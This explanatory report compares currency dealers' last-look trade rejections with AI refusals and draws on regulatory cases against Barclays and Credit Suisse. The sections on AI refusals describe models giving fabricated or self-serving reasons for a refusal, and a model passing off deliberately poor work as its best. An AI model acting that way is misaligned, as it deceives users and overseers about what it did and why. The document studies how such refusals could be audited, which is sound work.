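# Verifying the stated reasons behind an automated system's refusals

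## What is a last-look rejection, and how does it resemble an AI refusal?

Automated systems often give a reason when they turn down a request, such as an order sent to a bank's trading software or a question put to a chatbot. The person who asked can read the reason but can rarely inspect the process behind it, so a false reason may look just like a true one. A well-documented version of this problem arose in currency trading from a practice called last look. A dealer is a firm, often a large bank, that quotes prices for buying and selling currencies, and a client is a party that asks to trade on one of those quotes. Last look gives the dealer a final chance to accept or reject the client's request.

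### From quote to answer

Currencies have no central exchange. Dealers stream prices to clients directly and through electronic venues. There may be more than 20 such venues for the major currencies, according to *Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Walton, 2018). A price posted on a share exchange generally binds whoever posted it, but a dealer's streamed price is closer to an invitation to trade, and several steps must follow before the trade is complete. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021) describes these steps.

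The dealer sends a quote, and the client sends back a request to trade a certain amount at that price. The delay between the dealer's receipt of the request and its decision is called the hold time. During the hold time, the dealer's system runs a validity check to confirm that the details of the request make sense and that the client has enough credit. It also runs a price check, which compares the quoted price with the dealer's own estimate of the current price and rejects the request if the gap exceeds a set tolerance. Until the dealer answers, the client does not know whether it has traded, and after a rejection it may have to accept a worse price elsewhere.

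Hold times usually last milliseconds, and some dealers have dropped them. Barzykin (2026), of the bank HSBC, writes in *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making* that institutional dealers now decide as soon as a request arrives, and suggests that "price validation" may be a better name for the practice. Dealers still apply the tolerance because a quote can be out of date by the time the request reaches them.

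### Stale quotes and "toxic flow"

Dealers want last look mainly to protect themselves from trades on out-of-date quotes. Suppose the euro jumps on one venue and a fast trading firm reacts before a dealer has updated its price. The firm buys from the dealer at the old price and sells at the new one, with almost no risk. Traders call this latency arbitrage. Dealers face a related danger when they offer the same million euros on many venues, because a client can accept several of those quotes at once. The dealer then sells far more than it meant to and has to buy euros back.

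In the model that Cartea and colleagues built in 2018, the dealer cannot tell fast traders from slow ones. It sets its spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices, just wide enough to break even, so slow traders pay for the dealer's losses to fast ones. Last look lets the dealer reject the requests that would cost it most, which reduces its losses and, in a market with a single venue, narrows the spread. Slow traders benefit from the narrower spread, but they lose their most profitable trades to rejection. With two venues, the one with last look sometimes quotes the wider spread.

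Dealers call the orders they fear "toxic flow", a phrase with two meanings. New York's financial regulator used it in 2015 for orders that "seek to outflank and exploit a market maker's less nimble trading systems", as Courthouse News reported. That definition depends on the client's intent. *Detecting Toxic Flow* (Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2023) defines toxicity by outcome, calling a trade toxic if the client could reverse it at a profit within a given time. The paper examined 462,023 euro-dollar trades that six clients made with one broker in 2022. About 6.6% were toxic within one second and 69% within a minute.

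Chance alone can produce a pattern like that. If the exchange rate wanders at random with volatility σ, and the spread is *s*, the probability that a trade becomes profitable to reverse at some point within *G* seconds is

2 × (1 − Φ(*s* / (σ√*G*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As *G* grows, the probability approaches one, even for a client who knows nothing that the dealer does not.

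A price check measures only the move in the price, not the client's motive. A dealer that rejects a request because the price rose, and then tells the client that its order was an attempt at arbitrage, is therefore claiming more than the check showed. New York's regulator accepted last look as a defence against arbitrage. Steptoe's *NYDFS Cracks Down on Last Look* explains that the regulator objected to Barclays using it as a general filter against requests the bank expected to lose money on.

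### Symmetric and asymmetric checks

A symmetric check rejects a trade when the price has moved beyond the dealer's tolerance in either direction, while an asymmetric check rejects it only when the move is against the dealer. For example, a client asks to buy 1 million euros at 1.1000 dollars each from a dealer whose tolerance is half a pip (a pip is 0.0001 dollars). The dealer's gain or loss below is relative to selling the same euros at the current price.

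| Current price at the check | Dealer's result if it accepts | Symmetric check | Asymmetric check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1001 (up one pip) | loses $100 | rejects | rejects |
| 1.1000 (no change) | $0 | accepts | accepts |
| 1.0999 (down one pip) | gains $100 | rejects | accepts |

After the price rises, both checks reject the trade, so a client who sees only that rejection cannot tell which check the dealer uses. The checks produce different results only when the price falls.

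Suppose the client sends 100 such requests, the price rises a pip on half of them and falls a pip on the other half, and the client immediately buys at the new price after each rejection. Under the symmetric check, the client pays 1.1001 half the time and 1.0999 the other half, which averages out to the quoted 1.1000. Under the asymmetric check, it still pays 1.1001 after every rise but pays 1.1000 after every fall. The client therefore pays an extra $5,000 over the 100 requests, and the dealer gains the same sum on the 50 it accepts.

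This arithmetic leaves out the spread, which may compensate the client. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, is a very large client. Its paper *The Role of Last Look in Foreign Exchange Markets* (2015) treats the asymmetric check as an option that the client sells to the dealer, and says the client should receive tighter spreads and larger quoted amounts in return. Oomen's *Last look* (2017) compared several designs and found that the client's effective trading costs need not depend on which one the dealer picks. An asymmetric check can therefore be a fair bargain, but a client that does not know which check the dealer applies cannot judge the price of the option it is selling. Several of the Norwegian fund's dealers were also unable or unwilling to offer symmetric thresholds.

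### Refusals by AI systems

An AI system refuses when it does not deliver what the user asked for. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses by what the model delivers, regardless of what it announces, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then comply, or agree to a request and then don't fulfill it.

The refusal may come from the model itself, which has learned in training to decline certain kinds of request. It may instead come from a separate filter that screens requests or replies and blocks some of them. When Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, about 2% of the attempts returned an error showing that a safety filter had been triggered. The company that deploys the model may also have told it to refuse. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an order of authority in which instructions from the developer who builds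 a product on the model outrank those of the product's user. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks them to obey both, except where a request falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safer answer.

A retailer might build a shopping assistant on such a model and instruct it never to discuss rival shops. When a customer asks whether a kettle is cheaper elsewhere, the assistant declines. The customer can't tell from the reply whether the refusal came from the retailer's instruction, a filter or the model's own training.

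### Stated reasons and operative causes

The stated reason is what the refuser says caused the refusal. The operative cause is what actually caused it, and without that cause the request would have gone through. A stated reason is faithful if it matches the operative cause. For example, if the assistant refuses to compare prices with other shops because the retailer doesn't allow it, and says so, its stated reason is faithful.

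Suppose a shop's AI assistant refuses to compare prices and says it can't look up other shops' prices, when it has a working search tool. That reason is fabricated, because it played no part in the refusal. A dealer also fabricates a reason if it blames a technical fault for a trade it rejected because of its price check. CFO reported that Barclays clients who asked about rejections got misleading explanations or no answer.

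A vague reason is harder to call false. "This request goes against my guidelines" may be accurate, but it fits so many causes that the customer cannot check it or act on it.

A stated reason can be true but incomplete. Barzykin notes that dealers often vary their rejection rule with market conditions, their own holdings or their relationship to the client. For example, a dealer might normally tolerate a price move of one pip but allow one client only half a pip. If the price moves 0.7 of a pip, the dealer rejects that client's request and reports a failed price check. The check did fail, but the request would have passed under the usual tolerance, so the stricter limit also caused the rejection, and the dealer doesn't tell the client about it.

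A refuser can also give no reason. For example, a filter may return only a bare error, which Li and colleagues call "a maximally bare refusal". This leaves the customer uninformed but asserts nothing false. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its constitution for its model Claude, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. The passage allows Claude to keep its reasons for declining to itself, but says it should be open that it is not helping.

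The definition of operative cause is awkward to apply when either of two causes would be enough for a rejection. If a request fails both the credit check and the price check, removing only one failure would still leave a rejection, so neither passes the "without it" test. The same happens when a filter blocks a prompt that the model would have refused anyway. In these cases, an auditor has to remove both causes together or find out which acted first.

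A refusal is self-serving if its actual cause is a benefit to the refuser or to whoever controls it. This is separate from whether the stated reason is faithful. A rejection under an asymmetric check can be self-serving, and the shopping assistant's refusal is, but a dealer or retailer that openly states its rule deceives nobody. The worrying case is a self-serving refusal given with a more respectable reason. AI developers have interests that could cause such refusals. OpenAI, for example, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the goals of its Model Spec. A refusal that served that goal but cited the user's safety would be both self-serving and unfaithful.

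### How far the comparison goes

Last-look rejections and AI refusals are most alike in that the party refusing holds the evidence. The dealer estimates the current price itself and sets its own tolerance, and the Global Foreign Exchange Committee concedes that much of the information needed to judge a rejection "resides with the LP" (the liquidity provider, or dealer). AI users are in much the same position as the dealer's clients, since the AI company holds the instructions, the filter's records and the model.

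Refusers in both settings may also gain by hiding their reasons. In Barzykin's model, clients who meet frequent rejections send fewer requests, so a dealer could lose business if clients conclude that it rejects for its own profit. A customer who learned of the retailer's instruction might check prices elsewhere. Last look can legitimately protect against arbitrage, and AI refusals can legitimately protect people from harm, so a self-interested refuser can plausibly cite protection as its reason.

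The comparison weakens once an auditor looks inside the system. Programmers write a dealer's price check in code, so an auditor with the code, the tolerance and the recorded prices can work out what the answer should have been. A language model learns its behaviour, and its developer's written rules describe the behaviour the developer is aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes the Model Spec as a target for training and does not claim that the models already meet it. On the same day, Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, released a set of tests to measure how well OpenAI's models follow it. So even OpenAI cannot establish why a model refused by citing its own rule. This difference could shrink if dealers adopted learned models for their price checks. The neural network that Cartea and colleagues trained in 2023 already predicts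 from 183 inputs, in under a millisecond, whether a trade will turn toxic, although they used it to decide which trades a broker should keep on its own books and which it should pass on to the market.

AI refusals are also easier to disguise than last-look rejections. A client knows whether its trade went through and at what price, but a model can present deliberately poor work as its best, and the user may never learn that it refused.

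An AI refusal is easier to audit than a last-look rejection in one respect, because the auditor can resend the same prompt as often as they like, with or without the retailer's instruction, to see whether the answer changes. Nobody can return to a market at a given millisecond and resend a request with one detail changed. One repetition may not be enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Li and colleagues collected answers to 138 prompts in two separate rounds and found that the frequency of features such as apologies and moral criticism shifted by only about three percentage points on average. This is evidence that the overall style is stable, but it doesn't show how often an individual prompt flips from refusal to compliance.

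The auditor also needs the same model with the same settings. OpenAI changed the thinking-time settings of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT three times between January 10 and February 4, 2026. On February 13 it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, though programmers could still use them through its API.

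## How did regulators establish that banks gave false reasons for rejecting trades?

Nobody can rerun a rejected currency trade, so investigators have to rely on the software settings, trading records and staff messages that the bank kept. New York's banking regulator, the Department of Financial Services, brought two such cases. Barclays agreed to pay $150 million in November 2015 over last look alone. Credit Suisse agreed to pay $135 million in November 2017 over a wider range of misconduct that included last look. Both cases ended in consent orders, in which the regulator sets out its findings and the bank accepts a penalty without a trial.

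### How Barclays' defence became a filter

About 80% of Barclays' currency trading by volume ran through BARX, its electronic platform. The bank added last look to defend against latency arbitrage. Some clients traded by clicking on a screen, while others connected their own software to the bank's through an application programming interface (API). According to Euromoney's *Barclays' FX fine*, the bank's system treated use of the API as a "clear indication of customers' ability to engage in latency arbitrage" and held every order that arrived that way. If the price then moved against Barclays by more than a set threshold, the system classed the order as toxic and rejected it.

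An API connection is weak evidence of arbitrage, because a manufacturer that had automated its currency purchases could look the same to this system as a firm seeking stale quotes. The price check that followed could not distinguish them either. Courthouse News reported that the regulator found "a large number" of the trades Barclays rejected between 2009 and 2014 "were not truly examples of latency arbitrage or other toxic order flow". However, Finextra's *Barclays fined $150m for electronic FX trading misconduct* says the regulator accused the bank of failing only "in some instances" to separate toxic trades from fair ones.

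### What Barclays told its clients

The order gives many examples of clients complaining about rejected trades. The bank had prepared for such questions early. In October 2008 an employee in its New York client services team wrote that last look would let traders "profit check" orders. The employee advised staff to tell clients who called about a rejection that "THE TRADE WAS REJECTED BECAUSE OF LATENCY", and added "DO NOT talk about P&L [profit and loss] on trades".

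"Latency" means delay, and the bank had delayed the orders. Without the hold time, the price would have had less time to move and some of the rejected orders would have gone through. But a client would probably take the word to mean a slow network, or perhaps a suspicion of arbitrage, rather than a pause the bank had added so that it could watch the price before deciding. The explanation was true enough to survive a casual challenge, and the ban on mentioning profit and loss kept the rest from the client.

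In 2011 the managing director who ran automated electronic currency trading told staff to keep the sales team out of the matter and not to mention last look. "If you get enquiries just obfuscate and stonewall," the executive wrote. *Barclays fined another $150m over forex-rigging scandal* (Bourke, 2015) quotes another e-mail the same executive sent that year, which told staff what to do if rejections had jumped: "just blame it on the weekend IT release and say it's being fixed."

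The e-mail is damaging because the executive chose an IT release as the explanation without asking what had caused the rejections, and in the same message told staff not to discuss last look with sales. A release may well have taken place that weekend, and releases sometimes break things, but if the price check had caused the jump in rejections, the stated reason was fabricated.

Two years later, a support employee favoured telling clients that BARX support "cannot confirm or deny the existence of last look", according to Courthouse News. That answer is evasive, but it doesn't give a false reason for a failed trade. The regulator's summary said that when clients asked about rejected trades, Barclays withheld the reason, "instead citing technical issues or providing vague responses".

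Managers did not tell the sales team why trades were really being rejected, so a salesperson who blamed a faulty IT release may have believed that explanation. If someone else had invented it, questioning the salesperson would not have exposed that person. An auditor who asks a company's chatbot why it refused something may face a similar problem if the company wrote the explanation and the chatbot only passes it on.

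### The remedy

Barclays switched to a symmetric check in late 2014, after the investigation had begun. But the bank missed one of its trading platforms, and 7% of its trading volume stayed on the old rule until August 2015, according to Euromoney. The regulator also ordered Barclays to dismiss its global head of automated flow trading in electronic fixed income, currencies and commodities.

A bank that uses a symmetric check has less to hide, but its support desk can still give false answers. Steptoe notes that the regulator also faulted Barclays for not being open about its last-look policies and rejection rates. The currency industry's later code of conduct tried to fix that lack of openness.

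The regulator did not punish last look itself. After reading the order, Brad Bailey, an analyst at the research firm Celent, concluded in *A last look at Last Look?* (2015) that the fault lay in "improper customer notification and trading practice". David Mercer, chief executive of the trading venue LMAX Exchange and a campaigner against last look, told Euromoney that the practice would inevitably be gone within five years. It survived, including at Barclays, whose *Last Look Disclosure* lists it among the bank's automatic controls on trade requests.

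### Credit Suisse and "An error occurred"

The Credit Suisse order covers conduct from 2008 to 2015, and most of it has little to do with last look. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Pays $135 Million to Settle New York FX Probe* (2017) describes traders who shared confidential client orders with other banks and sometimes traded ahead of their own clients. In a scheme they called "building ammo", several banks handed their trades to one trader, who could then manipulate a currency's price. The penalty covers all of this conduct, so nobody can say how much of the $135 million was for last look.

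The regulator's complaint about Credit Suisse's use of last look resembled the one against Barclays. Credit Suisse used the function to abort legitimate trades from regular customers when those trades might lose the bank money. The customer saw only the message "An error occurred -- please contact Credit Suisse."

According to the regulator, Credit Suisse rejected these trades to avoid losses and did not tell clients so. Bloomberg's report is inconsistent about the reason. In one sentence, the bank rejected trades because they "would have been profitable for the bank", but two others describe trades that could cost the bank money. The first must be a mistake, because a bank has no reason to reject a trade that would earn it a profit.

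Credit Suisse's software attached an explanation to the rejection, whereas Barclays staff wrote theirs when clients asked. The software's message attributed the rejection to an error, but last look had stopped the trade as the bank intended. An investigator who knows that this message appeared after last-look rejections can therefore call it false without reading any e-mails.

It is harder to say whether anyone meant the error message to deceive. Programmers often write one catch-all message for anything that stops a transaction, so clients could have seen the same words whether the message was a lazy default or a deliberate cover story. Bloomberg quotes an executive on the bank's electronic platform who wrote in early 2012 that a priority was to "Improve order front running". That is strong evidence about trading ahead of clients, but not about who chose the error message or why.

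### Which evidence proved what

The two orders drew on different kinds of evidence, and each kind could support only part of the finding.

| Evidence | Barclays | Credit Suisse | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client complaints | Many examples in the order | None in Bloomberg's account | That clients asked, and what staff answered |
| Rejected trades | Many were not toxic | Some came from regular customers making legitimate trades | Whom the rule hit, and in which direction |
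| System settings | Held all API orders, rejected on moves against the bank | Showed "An error occurred" after a last-look rejection | What caused the rejection |
| Internal messages | "Profit check", "obfuscate and stonewall", "weekend IT release" | One about front-running, none about the error message | What staff knew and intended |

Client complaints gave regulators a starting point but could not prove that the banks' reasons were false. A client could report that its trades kept failing and that support had blamed a technical problem, but it had no way to rule that problem out.

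Trading records could have provided further evidence, because they can reveal an asymmetric check whatever the support desk says. They could also have undermined the story about the IT release, because a software fault would normally stop trades regardless of which way the price had moved. Neither Courthouse News nor Euromoney reports that the regulator ran such a statistical test on the records. It may not have needed one, because Barclays' settings already showed that the system rejected orders based on price without checking whether the client was an arbitrageur.

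Neither the trading records nor the settings could show that anyone lied. The records would be identical whether an employee sincerely believed that a bad software release had caused a run of rejections or made the story up. The finding that Barclays' staff knowingly misled clients therefore rested on the internal messages. If the managing director had given the same instructions by phone, the regulator would still have had evidence of a one-sided rule and a set of wrong explanations, but much less evidence that anyone had planned them.

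### Deutsche Bank: a similar rule, a different finding

A one-sided check was not enough to bring a penalty in the case of a third bank, Deutsche Bank. In 2010 it began adding a delay of a fraction of a second before its price check, and it rejected a trade if the price had moved in the client's favour by more than the tolerance it had set for that client. The same New York regulator settled with the bank in June 2018 for $205 million over other misconduct in its currency business. FindKnowDo's *Investment Bank Settles New York DFS Foreign Exchange Trading Allegations* lists coordination with traders at other banks among the allegations. On last look, however, the regulator found that Deutsche Bank had "as a general matter" set its checks properly, had fitted them to the risks its clients posed, and had disclosed them.

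That finding appears in a court opinion by Lorna Schofield, a federal judge in New York who heard a client's lawsuit over the practice. Schofield (2018), in *Axiom Investment Advisors, LLC et al v. Deutsche Bank AG*, also describes internal messages similar to Barclays'. The plaintiffs' expert cited e-mails and chats from 2011 suggesting that Deutsche Bank kept its delay short so that human traders would not notice it, and that it told support staff not to reveal the delay to clients. Schofield gave these messages little weight because they "lack sufficient context to determine the extent of their relevance" and did not outweigh ample evidence that many clients knew about the practice.

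Some of those clients had found out about the delay by measuring response times. After 2012, most of the clients subject to the delay moved to a faster Deutsche Bank platform, where their servers sat next to the bank's. Because messages took almost no time to travel between the servers, clients could time the bank's responses and work out how much delay it had added. E-mails from 2012 and 2013 show that two clients were unhappy with slow responses and low acceptance rates. They negotiated faster responses and more accepted trades in exchange for wider spreads.

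The Deutsche Bank messages, as described in the opinion, were instructions to staff to keep quiet. A bank could have given those instructions to protect its methods from fast traders, and they don't show what clients were told instead. Barclays' messages went further and included the false reason itself, "Blame it on the weekend IT release," which is much harder to explain innocently.

### What the settlements left undecided

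The regulator did not have to prove fraud to impose either penalty. Its core finding against Credit Suisse, quoted in FindKnowDo's *NY Department of Financial Services Fines Bank*, was that the bank had behaved improperly "by failing to implement effective controls over its FX business". Credit Suisse neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, and pointed out that the settlement "does not involve any fraud-based violations". Barclays confirmed its settlement and said it was cooperating with other investigations.

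Courts still give consent orders some weight. In the Deutsche Bank case, Schofield treated the regulator's findings as admissible evidence because they came from an official investigation. But a bank may settle to end an expensive dispute, and the wording of an order is partly negotiated. The quoted e-mails are stronger evidence than the order's conclusions, since Barclays' staff wrote them years before the settlement negotiations.

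A lawsuit that might have tested those conclusions ended in a settlement. Axiom Investment Advisors, which traded currencies electronically, sued Barclays in the same month as the consent order. It alleged that the bank had used last look to reject hundreds of trades a day between 2009 and 2015, according to FinanceFeeds' *Is this the end of last look execution?*, and that it cancelled trades "with little or no explanation". Barclays denied the allegations but agreed to pay $50 million. The official notice, Scott+Scott and Korein Tillery's *If you Submitted a Trade or Trade Instruction for an FX Instrument* (2016), covers clients whose orders were subject to last look on BARX between June 2008 and April 2016. Axiom put their number at under 1,000, which means an average of more than $50,000 each before legal fees. The lawyers received $8.75 million, according to Law360's *Axiom Investment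 Advisors, LLC v. Barclays Bank PLC* (2015).

The settlement compensated clients for past rejections and also required Barclays to make available what its currency staff knew about how last look worked, whom it affected and by how much. Clients could not get this information from their own trading records. Axiom's lawyers wanted it for their cases against other banks, and *Barclays opens up forex desks to last-look lawsuit*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, suggested that obtaining it through the courts might otherwise have taken them years.

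Axiom's case against Deutsche Bank got further, but it also did not settle whether banks had lied. Axiom argued in its complaint that clients could not know whether last look had delayed or rejected any given trade. Dealers had said publicly that last look stopped a single order from producing several trades. Axiom called this explanation "pretextual and misleading", arguing that dealers did not limit last look to that purpose.

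In an earlier opinion in *Axiom Investment Advisors, LLC et al v. Deutsche Bank AG*, Schofield (2017) dismissed the claims of deceptive practices without deciding whether the explanation was false. The New York law covers conduct aimed at consumers, and she held that electronic currency trading does not qualify. The contract claims survived because the bank's terms did not make clear whether it could withdraw a price after receiving an order. In 2018 she refused to let Axiom sue on behalf of other clients as a group, because so many of them had known about last look that each would have to prove separately what it had understood the bank to be promising.

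## What must currency dealers disclose about rejections, and who checks it?

The settlements with Barclays and Credit Suisse bound only those two banks. For the rest of the market, the main standard on last look is the FX Global Code, a set of 55 principles first published in May 2017. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), a forum of central banks and private firms, maintains the Code. Firms may voluntarily sign a public Statement of Commitment to it. According to the GFXC's *FX Global Code*, the principles create no legal obligations, and following them is no defence for a firm that breaks the law.

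The committee asks dealers to publish a description of the rule they will use to reject requests (advance disclosure) and to give reasons for individual rejections (per-refusal reasons).

### Principle 17

Principle 17 of the Code covers last look. At a minimum, a dealer should tell clients whether and how a price move in either direction may affect its decision, how long the decision usually takes, and why it uses last look. It should use last look only to check that a request is valid and that the quoted price is still current, not to find out what clients want to trade when it has no intention of accepting their requests.

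The first version of the principle was less firm about what a dealer may do while the client waits. Suppose a client asks to buy 50 million euros, and the dealer buys euros for itself before answering. This may raise the price enough that the client's request fails the price check. The dealer can then reject the request and truthfully report that the price moved, without mentioning that its own buying caused the move. The client has to buy elsewhere at the higher price.

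In May 2017 the Code called trading on a client's request during this time "likely inconsistent with good market practice". The committee asked the industry whether that wording was strong enough, and GFXC (2017) reported 33 responses, about half from banks. Around a third thought the practice could help clients, for instance because a dealer that can cover its risk first may accept a trade it would otherwise reject. Around two thirds opposed it, and many of them knew of no evidence that clients benefited. In December 2017 the committee changed the Code to say that dealers should not do it.

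The committee worried that a firm could trade on a client's request while having sole discretion to reject it. Many firms in the market could not prove whether such trading helped or hurt the client. The committee left an exception for "cover and deal", in which a dealer, often a small bank, buys the currency from someone else before selling it to the client. The client must understand the arrangement, the dealer must document it, and the whole amount bought must go to the client. Some respondents also wanted every price check to be symmetric, but the committee considered that outside the scope of the exercise.

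The current edition of the Code dates from December 2024. GFXC's *Outcomes of the Three-Year Review of the FX Global Code* (2025) lists changes to five principles, including Principle 9 but not Principle 17. The changes to Principle 9 concern the sharing of client data. Under Principle 9, firms should also "be truthful in their statements" and make clients aware of the grounds on which they might reject requests. A dealer that blamed a weekend IT release for rejections caused by its price check would break Principle 9 even if its advance disclosure were perfect.

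### The 2021 guidance

Principle 17 leaves a lot open, including how long a dealer may wait and what it should tell a client after a rejection. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee addressed both in its August 2021 guidance, which is not formally part of the Code.

Under the guidance, any delay beyond the time needed for the validity and price checks is contrary to Principle 17. The trade press calls this "additional hold time". Dealers should also disclose their shortest and longest hold times and the circumstances in which these may change.

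Under current guidance, dealers may use either a symmetric or an asymmetric (one-sided) price check, but they should tell clients in advance which one they use. An older industry code from ACI, an association of financial market professionals, was stricter. Finance Magnates' *Years of FX Market Manipulation Push ACI to Update Code of Conduct* quotes a clause stating that using algorithms solely to accept trades favourable to the bank and reject the others "should be avoided".

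Dealers should be able to give a "clear and unambiguous" reason for each rejection, stating at least whether the validity check or the price check failed. They should record the reason and be able to supply it at the time if the client asks. Credit Suisse's message "An error occurred" would not meet this standard.

A dealer that tells a client its trade "failed price check" would meet the disclosure standard, even if the dealer had quietly set a stricter tolerance for that client than for others. A client that keeps its own price records can work out which way the price moved, but it can't tell from one rejection whether the dealer would have accepted the same trade from another client.

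### One dealer's disclosure sheet

The committee designed a standard form, the Disclosure Cover Sheet, with tick boxes and short text answers, to make dealers' statements easier to compare. XTX Markets, a large non-bank currency dealer, completed one in September 2025. The table shows the main answers on last look in XTX Markets' *Liquidity Provider Disclosure Cover Sheet* (2025) and whether a client could test them.

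| XTX's answer | Can a client test it? |
|---|---|
| It uses last look | Yes. A rejected request at a quoted price confirms it |
| Its check is symmetric by default and asymmetric if the client asks | Partly. The client needs many requests and its own record of prices |
| It typically decides within 0 to 1 millisecond (99th percentile) | Partly. The client can time the reply, but that includes the journey across the network |
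| It adds no delay and starts its checks on receipt | Partly. A delay of 100 milliseconds would show, but a fraction of a millisecond might not |
| Technical failures may change the hold time | No. The evidence of a failure is in XTX's own systems |
| It never trades during the hold time | No. The client can see prices move, but not who moved them |

A client might ask for the asymmetric check because it wants fewer rejections. In the earlier example, the symmetric check rejected all 100 requests and the asymmetric check rejected only half. A company that must pay a supplier in euros by noon may care more about getting the trade done than about half a cent per hundred euros.

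The hold time is the most precise answer on the sheet, but it is a 99th percentile, meaning that 99% of decisions fall within it. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 could take longer without contradicting it, and a dealer could gain a lot by delaying a well-chosen 1% of requests. XTX states that it adds no delay, and nothing on the sheet suggests otherwise, but a client would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from a slow computer in so few cases.

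The answer about technical failures is reasonable, since computers do fail, but a client can't check it without XTX's logs. Barclays' staff gave the same kind of explanation when they wanted clients to stop asking.

The form has no box for the size of the tolerance or the share of requests the dealer rejects. XTX points readers to a longer document for how it applies its tolerance. The lack of a box for rejection rates is surprising because New York's regulator had faulted Barclays for secrecy about its own.

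### The UK regulator and the end of added delays

Before the standard forms existed, clients had to work out each dealer's practice from its own documents. Risk.net's *From BAML to UBS* compared 15 banks and found that six disclosed a delay on top of last look. At Goldman Sachs, this delay was up to 200 milliseconds in some cases. Other banks made vague statements or none.

Some firms thought the 2021 guidance was vague enough to let them keep their delays, according to FX Week's *FCA move brings regulatory risk to use of hold times*. The committee's chair, Guy Debelle, rejected that reading in September 2021. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also rejected it that November, after confirming its interpretation with the committee. The FCA warned that dealers should not prolong the wait to see "if future prices move in their favour", whatever they call the practice. It also expected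 firms that had signed the Code to explain whether their price checks were symmetric.

The first group of cover sheets came out the next month. According to FX Markets' *Direction of travel on last look becomes clear*, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and UBS had publicly given up their added delays by early 2022, while NatWest Markets had kept its own. Credit Suisse and Commerzbank then dropped theirs. By the time Bank of America, BNP Paribas and Nomura did the same, most of the 25 largest dealers had dropped their added delays, according to FX Markets' *BNPP, BofA and Nomura ditch last look add-on*. BNP Paribas had previously applied a 150-millisecond delay, and its new sheet gave a hold time of typically up to 25 milliseconds.

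Disclosure may have led the dealers to drop the delays, but they were also responding to a regulator's warning. The warning and the first sheets came about a month apart, so their effects are hard to separate. NatWest Markets' sheet is evidence that publication alone did not force a dealer to change, at least not immediately. The record of who dropped the delays also comes largely from the dealers' own statements. In its new sheet, Credit Suisse stated that it "does not incorporate any delay that is additional to what is required", which is nearly the committee's own wording. This told clients that the bank considered itself compliant, but they could not verify the claim by timing the bank's responses.

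The FX Global Code has some force in Britain because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recognises it. People who work at FCA-regulated firms must observe proper standards of market conduct, and the FCA generally accepts behaviour in line with a recognised code as meeting that duty. It renewed its recognition of the Code in November 2025 for three years. But the FCA's *Recognised industry codes* describes such codes as not mandatory and "just one factor" in enforcement decisions.

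Some dealers apparently still use asymmetric hold times, which typically means they take longer to reject a request than to accept it. Lambert (2025), who covers the industry for the trade site The Full FX, wrote in *UK Regulator Renews Recognition of FX Global Code* that the practice is "still a feature of the FX market", especially on platforms that host many dealers, but gave no figures.

### How many dealers have published

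Risk.net's *Almost half of top LPs yet to publish GFXC disclosures*, apparently from July 2022, found that 11 of the 25 largest dealers had not published a disclosure cover sheet. GFXC's *Disclosure Cover Sheets* describes completion as voluntary and lets a dealer show its sheet only to clients who request it, although the Risk.net article described the sheets as required and the GFXC did set an end-of-July deadline. A dealer without a public sheet may therefore still have given its clients information.

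The committee revised the sheets in December 2024 and considered up to a year a reasonable time for firms to adopt them. A year later, GFXC's *Minutes* (2025) recorded "relatively low" adoption of the new version. GFXC's *Minutes* (2026), from June, again reported low adoption among both dealers and trading platforms. The committee's working group attributed this to low awareness, the sheets' voluntary status and their separation from the Code itself. Neither set of minutes gives a percentage, and some dealers may have left an older sheet in place.

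Over the same six months, the number of Statements of Commitment rose from 1,388 to 1,549. Most of that increase came from adding an Indonesian register with 120 statements. The total also includes asset managers, central banks and others that never reject a trade request, so it is a poor measure of how many dealers have explained their rejections.

### The case for disclosure, and its limits

Clients can check a dealer's published rule against their own trading records. When Barclays support staff refused to tell a client whether last look existed, the client had no statement to check. If a dealer states that it decides within 5 milliseconds, but a client whose servers sit next to the dealer's keeps waiting 150 milliseconds for rejections, the client has evidence that the statement is wrong. Publication also lets clients compare dealers and move their business. Before the first cover sheets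 appeared, FX Markets' *First wave of GFXC cover sheets expected December 17* reported that a senior Bank of England official expected this kind of transparency to lead to tighter last-look policies.

But each dealer fills in its own sheet and decides how many internal checks to make before publishing it. The committee recommends that the dealer review the sheet yearly, but its guidance on the sheets does not ask for an outside audit. Trading platforms don't provide that outside check either. LSEG, an exchange group that runs a trading platform, states in its *Multi-Dealer Platform Disclosure Cover Sheet* that it is responsible only for storing and reporting what users tell it about their commitment to the Code, and that it does not vouch for anyone's conduct.

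The 2021 guidance relies on a dealer's managers to oversee last look. Lambert (2021), in *Has the FX Market Finally Solved Last Look?*, objected that the same managers were in place when the worst delays were common. At Barclays, the executive in charge had given the instruction to stonewall clients. In practice, clients have to do most of the checking. The guidance lists warning signs for them to look for in their own trading data, such as replies that take longer than the dealer disclosed.

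Clients on anonymous platforms are in a weaker position. They may be able to see that one dealer, known only by a code, rejects them more often than the others, but they don't know which dealer's cover sheet to read. The committee acknowledged this problem in 2017, when it doubted that disclosure could yet replace firmer rules.

Lambert also worried that asking dealers to disclose one-sided practices makes those practices look legitimate. This objection is strongest for clients with little choice of dealer. A large fund that learns a check is one-sided can demand a better price, but a small company may not be able to.

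Dealers reply that a short delay makes the price check more accurate, because a price checked at once may already be out of date and waiting for the next update avoids that. *From BAML to UBS* gave the interval between updates as 5 milliseconds on one major trading venue and 25 on another. That could justify a wait of up to 25 milliseconds, but BNP Paribas's old delay of 150 milliseconds was long enough for six updates from the slower venue and 30 from the faster one. XTX had also used this argument, but it dropped its delay soon after the Code appeared, citing the shrinking gaps between updates, according to LeapRate's *XTX Markets moves Forex business to ‘zero hold time’ last look model*.

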